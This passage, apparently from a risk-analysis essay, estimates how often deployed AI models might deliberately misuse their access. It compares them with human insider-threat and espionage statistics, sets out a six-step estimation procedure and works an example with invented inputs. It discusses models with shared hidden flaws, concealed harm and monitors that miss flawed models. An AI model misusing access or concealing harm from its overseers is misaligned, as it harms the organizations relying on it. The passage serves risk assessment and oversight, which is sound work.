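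Other considerations raise the limit. Developers often build a new model from an older one and train it on similar data, so ten models may count as fewer than ten independent trials. If the ten came from three families whose members all behave alike, they would count as only three trials, and the limit would be 63 percent. Monitoring may also have missed some flawed models. If it catches only half of them, the limit for ten models doubles to 52 percent.

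The American espionage rate is based on about 100 million person-years, in which millions of people made mostly separate decisions. To show that the risk per model is at most one in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 independent models with clean records, far more than they could supply.

Better evidence will probably have to come from studying the models themselves. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically, even when testers can't find an input that makes it do so. If methods like this work, a developer could estimate the probability of a rare danger before it occurs. The estimate would still depend on how closely the inputs testers consider match those the model receives in use.

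### A procedure for using human figures

Figures about how organizations behave are safer to apply to AI systems than figures about the insiders, because the same managers and administrators will be in charge whether an employee or a model misuses its access.

| Human figure | What to do with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% of known insider incidents handled internally | Borrow as a rough guess | Managers have similar reasons to keep AI incidents quiet |
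| 26% of saboteurs used access that nobody had disabled after they left | Borrow as a warning | Administrators can forget an AI agent's account just as easily |
| Damage possible with a given level of access | Adjust for speed | A model may do in an hour what takes a person months |
| 15 to 50 deliberate incidents per million employee-years | Convert to tasks and use as a benchmark | A year of a model's work is not comparable to a person's |
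| Espionage rate among cleared people | Drop as an estimate | It reflects human motives, vetting and fear of prison |
| 2 to 10 real spies for each known one | Drop | Developers can measure what their monitors miss |
| 2.8 years from first act to arrest | Drop | The delay depends on when somebody searches the logs |
| Debt, divorce and other personal warning signs | Drop | They have no equivalent in a model |

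Converting the company rate to a rate per task requires a guess about how many tasks an employee does in a year. If the number is 1,000, then 15 to 50 incidents per million employee-years is one incident per 20 to 67 million tasks. A model that deliberately misused its access once in every million tasks would do so 20 to 67 times as often as the average employee. This comparison can help an organization decide how much misuse it is willing to accept, but it doesn't predict how often a model will misuse its access.

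To produce the prediction itself, an analyst can follow these steps:

1. Decide which acts count, and keep separate counts of errors, workarounds, concealed harm and manipulation by outsiders.
2. Look for records of the same model doing similar work with similar access. Even a short record of this kind is better than a human rate.
3. Estimate the chance that the model has a shared flaw, using the number of comparable models and the results of tests on this one. The number of instances is irrelevant here.
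4. Estimate separately how often an instance would misuse its access if the flaw exists, and how often if it doesn't.
5. Report the average number of incidents, the chance of at least one, and the likely number if the flaw exists.
6. Repeat the estimate whenever the model, its tasks or its access changes.

Suppose a company plans to run 100,000 instances of an AI system for a year. It believes that each instance has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing its access, independently of the others. It also believes there is a 5 percent chance that all the instances share a flaw, which would add one in 10,000 to each instance's chance of misuse.

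average incidents = 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.6

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.95 × e^(−0.1) = 14 percent

Allowing for the possible flaw makes the average number of incidents six times as high, but raises the chance of at least one incident only from 9.5 to 14 percent. If the flaw exists, the company should expect about ten incidents.

All these inputs are invented, and the 5 percent affects the result most. The average would be 0.2 incidents at 1 percent and 2.7 at 26 percent, the upper limit from ten clean models. Human data can't narrow that range, because the loyalty of millions of employees isn't evidence about whether one set of weights has a flaw.
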